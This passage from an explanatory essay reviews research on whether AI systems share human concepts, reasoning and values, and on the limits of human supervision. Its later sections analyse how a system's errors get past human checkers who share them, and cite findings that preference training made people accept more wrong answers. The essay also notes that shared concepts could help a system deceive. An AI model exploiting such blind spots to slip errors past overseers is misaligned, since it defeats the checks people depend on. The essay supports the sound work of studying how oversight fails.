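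Mistakes about *c* distort the robot's prediction more than mistakes about *p*. If it wrongly puts *c* at 0.4, its prediction changes from −8.9 to −4.4. If it wrongly puts *p* at 0.4 instead, the prediction changes only to −11.4. The similarities between what people have taught the system and what they haven't therefore matter most, and they are also the hardest for a teacher to notice.

Wynn and colleagues tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to each other. Simulated learners then chose actions and received the moral ratings, with some noise, as rewards. Each learner used a fixed measure of similarity between actions, taken from one of 20 language models. The learners trained on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25. Those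 with more human-like similarity measures received higher rewards and chose fewer immoral actions, both during training and afterwards.

Most of these results carried over to ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness. The exception was an action's difficulty, for which human-like similarities gave no reliable advantage on new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the person. In a control test that based rewards on the number of characters in each description, human similarities did not give the best results.

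The learners got only the similarities from the models, and they improved every time the researchers moved a model's similarities gradually towards people's. This makes it less likely that models with human-like similarities helped only because they were better in other ways. A more serious doubt is that people may call two thefts alike partly because both are wrong, in which case their similarity ratings would already contain some of the moral verdicts the learner is supposed to work out.

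The effect was also much weaker in a more realistic test. When nine chatbots chose the actions themselves, the correlation between human-like similarities and reward was 0.1, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward. Most of the chatbots averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, so there was little room for improvement, and a harder test might show a larger effect.

Sharing people's concepts doesn't make a system share their values. A con artist, for example, may agree with a victim about which lies are alike and use that knowledge to pick a better lie. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like concepts as helpful but not sufficient for value alignment.

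### How human the concepts of current systems are

Psychologists in the 1970s found that people see some members of a category as better examples of it than others. A robin, for instance, seems a more typical bird than a penguin does. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues compared data from those studies with the concepts of more than 40 language models. The models broadly agreed with people on which things belong to which category, but they captured finer distinctions less well.

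The models also compressed their concepts more than people do. Compressing a category means keeping what its members share and dropping what sets them apart. People do this too, so someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. But people keep more detail than the most compact representation would, and *From Tokens to Thoughts* suggests that this seemingly wasteful detail preserves shades of meaning that depend on context.

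Moral rules often depend on such shades of meaning. Falsely telling a friend that you like their haircut and falsely telling a bank that you have a job are both deception. A system that stored little beyond that category might apply what it learned about one to the other. This is a guess about values based on a study of ordinary categories, and Shani and colleagues warn that their measures don't capture every aspect of how people form abstract concepts. They also compared the lists of numbers that stand for words, and a model may draw finer distinctions once it has processed a whole sentence.

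Vision models have trouble with the broadest distinctions. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that models could group similar dog breeds but captured what a dog and a fish have in common much less systematically. One model put lizards near plants and fruit because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

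The researchers corrected this by training on human similarity judgements, starting with existing data in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. Because the data covered only 1,854 objects, the researchers first adjusted one model, the teacher, to reproduce people's choices. The teacher then labelled a huge number of new sets of three pictures, and other models learned from its labels. The labels included how uncertain people would be, so if people would split 60 to 40 over which picture was odd, the models learned that split.

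In a test of the result, 473 people judged new sets of pictures. On questions about broad categories, the models matched the majority's choice 36–57% of the time before this training and 66–69% of the time afterwards. A random guess would match it 33% of the time. The trained models matched the majority more often than individual people did, who agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The models also became less certain on the questions that took people longer to answer.

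The training also made the models more useful. When they had only one labelled picture of each category to learn from, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photos that people find easy but models often get wrong. This may be because a model that has learned what an animal is from one picture of a lizard will do better on the next animal if it doesn't group lizards with fruit.

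Vision models with human-like concepts therefore performed better, with no obvious drawbacks. But Muttenthaler and colleagues don't recommend copying people completely. They note that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, and suggest looking for ways to learn from people without adopting them.

### Systems that reason as their users would

Reasoning is harder to compare than concepts, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems should reason as people do. In *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) want developers to be able to offer systems that reason this way to people who prefer them. In one of their examples, a physician's hospital requires an AI system to decide which dying patient gets a kidney. They ask whether the physician would want a system that decides as the physician would when calm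 and rested, or one that reaches similar decisions by a method foreign to the physician.

Two methods of choosing who gets a kidney can agree on most patients and still disagree in important cases. Suppose an AI system adds the years of life each patient would gain to the years they have waited, and picks the patient with the highest total. A physician gives priority to anyone who has waited more than five years, and only then considers the years gained. If the patient who has waited longest would also gain the most, both choose the same person. But if one patient would gain 20 years and has waited two, and another would gain eight and has waited six, the system compares 22 with 14 and picks the first, while the physician picks the second. Keswani and colleagues report that many people interviewed about kidney allocation described rules with thresholds like the physician's. The usual models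 of such choices add up weighted factors instead.

They also surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary kinds of AI. One could not say how it reached its decisions. The other two explained themselves accurately, but one reasoned very differently from the participant, in a way that could feel foreign, while the other reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. They told participants that all three were equally accurate.

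Most participants (86.6%) said they could imagine a case in which they would prefer the third kind. A statistically reliable majority chose it in 5 of 16 areas of use, including moral advice, the allocation of medical resources, bail decisions and military targeting. Participants were least likely to care which kind they got for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over a quarter rated it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter rated it very desirable. More than half rated truthful explanations essential or very desirable, and the same was true of correcting systematic errors or biases.

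The 86.6% figure is weak evidence, since respondents had to imagine only one case to answer yes. The descriptions were also uneven. Few people would choose a foreign adviser over a thoughtful, informed one, so their choice doesn't show whether they liked the human reasoning or the thoughtfulness. The 5 areas out of 16 are more informative, because people evidently didn't choose the attractive description everywhere. But the survey described the explanations as accurate, which developers can't yet promise for current models, and it recorded what people said they would prefer, not what they use.

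Keswani and colleagues cite other evidence about trust. In one study, dermatologists trusted a skin cancer diagnosis system more when its explanations overlapped with their own. In research on military medics, the medics were willing to hand decisions to a colleague who accepted more or less risk than they would, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to hand them to a colleague who favoured patients from their own group. A system may therefore not need to match its user in everything, as long as it stays within the limits the user considers essential.

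None of this shows that people are better at understanding or predicting human-like reasoning. Keswani and colleagues think people probably are, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly. Measuring trust is a poor substitute for such a test, because the dermatologists' trust would also rise if they and the system made the same mistake.

### Rules instead of imitation

A system that learns from what people do will also learn their faults. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) object to training systems to match observed human behaviour, which includes RLHF. They prefer that developers write down the principles a system should follow. They also accept learning from people after release, when someone inspects how a system makes decisions and corrects what is wrong, because such changes are easier to see than those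 made during the original training.

Part of their case comes from survey research. Some people never receive the survey, some refuse to answer, and some tend to agree with whatever the question proposes or to pick the first or last option. A larger sample doesn't remove these distortions. The people who rate AI answers are also a sample, and Rodemann and colleagues argue that using their choices without stating whom they are assumed to represent amounts to assuming that they represent everyone.

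Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, a consistency rule called transitivity. Most people accept this rule, but in experiments they often break it without noticing, especially when they have many options. Rodemann and colleagues think an AI system should follow the rule and ignore the lapses. One method they recommend is to ask a person to compare A with B and B with C, then infer the preference for A over C without asking.

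This removes the contradiction from the data but doesn't resolve it. Suppose a person choosing a flat prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the system asks only about the first two pairs, it concludes that A is best and C is worst. If it asks only about the last two, it concludes that B is best and A is worst. The order of the questions therefore determines which flat the person gets, and they never learn that their preferences conflict.

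RLHF also does not simply copy such contradictions. A reward model gives each option a single score, so its rankings are always transitive. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally often and equally strongly, the best-fitting scores are equal. Such circular preferences are therefore a weaker argument against RLHF than a preference for confident or agreeable answers, which a single score can represent.

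Their main practical example compares two methods of choosing each next word from the probabilities that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, assigns. The first method produced text that statistically resembled human writing more closely, scoring 87% against 83%. The second scored higher, 90% to 82%, on a fixed formula that measures coherence and lack of repetition. Human judges found the second method's text more coherent 66% of the time and more fluent about 60% of the time.

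So the model that imitated human writers more closely pleased human readers less. But the judges' choices are also observed human behaviour, and Rodemann and colleagues rely on them to decide which formula is better. The example is a reason to distinguish how people write from what they want to read, but not to distrust preferences as a target. It also concerns a choice made after training, whereas Rodemann and colleagues object to what happens during training.

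They also point to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games and became stronger than the earlier version of AlphaGo, which had studied them and been held back by them. This worked because the rules of Go determine who wins. There is no such rule for who should get the kidney, and anyone who writes one has to get it from people. Rodemann and colleagues would answer that people are better at stating principles than at following them. That is plausible for transitivity, which nearly everyone accepts, but less so for whether waiting time should count for more than years of life gained.

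Keswani and colleagues raise a different problem with written principles. Developers already train some models to follow a list of principles, and the models cite them in their explanations. But the training influences behaviour only indirectly, and nobody can reliably verify that a principle caused a decision or that the model will still apply it in unfamiliar situations.

The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Keswani and colleagues want a system to point out conflicts between what its user says and does, rather than copy whatever the user does. If a hiring manager says they value a range of educational backgrounds but mostly picks graduates of elite universities, the system would ask whether to follow the stated value or the past choices. The user would then supply the principle, after some reflection, and could also mark habits for the system to avoid. The groups disagree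 about whose principles count. A rule that everyone can read is easier to criticise than thousands of personal ones, and some managers would, on reflection, still choose the elite universities.

### Strengthening the people who supervise

People would still need to judge what an AI system does even if it reasoned as humans do or followed written principles. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing a finished system, and that developers have studied it remarkably little. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision. Someone overseeing an AI agent that allocates council housing could encounter all five in a single week.

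One is biased, context-dependent judgement. The supervisor may approve a decision on Monday and reject a similar one on Tuesday because of the cases that came just before it. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by some of the same researchers, mentions that adding an irrelevant option can change people's preference between two others. Psychologists have known about such effects for decades, but AI researchers have rarely allowed for them when people compare long written answers.

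People also hold different and conflicting values. One supervisor would house the family with the youngest children first, while another would start with the person who has waited longest. Training them both to judge more carefully won't make them agree, and averaging their verdicts may produce a policy that neither accepts. Rodemann and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of seemingly mild conditions, so someone has to decide which condition to give up.

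The supervisor can review only so many decisions. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day. The supervisor's time and attention are limited, so they can read only a sample and have to guess which decisions to include.

People also have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise. The supervisor can see that a family moved in and is content, but not how another family would have fared in the same flat, or what the agent would have done if the applicant's name had been different. People can also verify only what they have the expertise to judge. If the agent rejects a building because of a calculation about its foundations, a housing officer can't tell whether the calculation is right.

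Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI systems produce more work and more of it exceeds people's expertise. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* includes the related task of designing evaluation procedures that minimize systematic human error. These are research plans, and the evidence on amplification so far is mixed. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, AI help made people worse at judging the questions that the AI got wrong.

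A common proposal for amplification is to divide a hard question into easier ones. According to Bowkis and colleagues, most such schemes assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. The parts need to be much easier than the whole because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of parts. If a verdict depends on ten parts, a person judges each correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% accuracy per part, all ten will be right about 90% of the time. Whether alignment research can be divided into parts that easy is still an open question.

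A system that predicted human judgements well might reduce the work, but it couldn't replace the people. *Human-AI Complementarity* accepts that AI systems may become good at predicting how people would want them to behave in unfamiliar situations, but considers it unlikely that a system could work this out in completely new situations without consulting anyone.

### When being alike hides mistakes

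Whether human-like systems make supervision easier depends on which of their mistakes the supervisor would also make. Let *e* be the share of cases a system gets wrong, and *s* the share of those errors that its checker would make too. If the checker catches every other error, which is optimistic, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

$$e \times s$$

On the questions Shi and colleagues used, *s* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 63% when people worked alone and 79% when they first saw Sonnet's suggestions and reasons.

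Training a system to be more human-like can change both numbers. Suppose it starts with an error rate of 10%, and the checker would make half of these errors too:

| System | Errors (*e*) | Shared by the checker (*s*) | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| After losing only its inhuman errors | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| After losing those and learning some human ones | 8% | 100% | 8% |

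In the second row, no more errors get through than before, even though every remaining error is the kind people make. The training removed only errors the checker would have caught, which saved the checker work and would protect users wherever nobody checks. In the third row, the system is more accurate than it was at the start, yet more of its errors reach users. A company that measured only accuracy would count this as progress.

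Muttenthaler and colleagues' models may belong in the second row, since they improved on photos that people find easy. However, the researchers didn't measure whether people also make the models' remaining errors. Preference training on hurried judgements can produce something like the third row. After such training, the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments were hardly more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. The objection by Rodemann and colleagues applies to the third row but is weak against the second.

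Whether a system should reason as people do also depends on what it is for. Keswani and colleagues mostly consider systems that act in someone's place, and they accept that one that reasons differently from people can catch errors they miss. A physician may reasonably want a stand-in to follow their own rules for allocating kidneys but want a second opinion from a system that uses different rules. However, the physician is the person least likely to notice the stand-in's mistakes, because it copies their reasoning. If both undervalue older patients for the same bad reason, the system's explanation will be truthful and familiar, and the physician will approve it. The hospital would do better to have someone with different training review the decisions, or to change only the patient's age in a sample of cases and see whether the system chooses differently.
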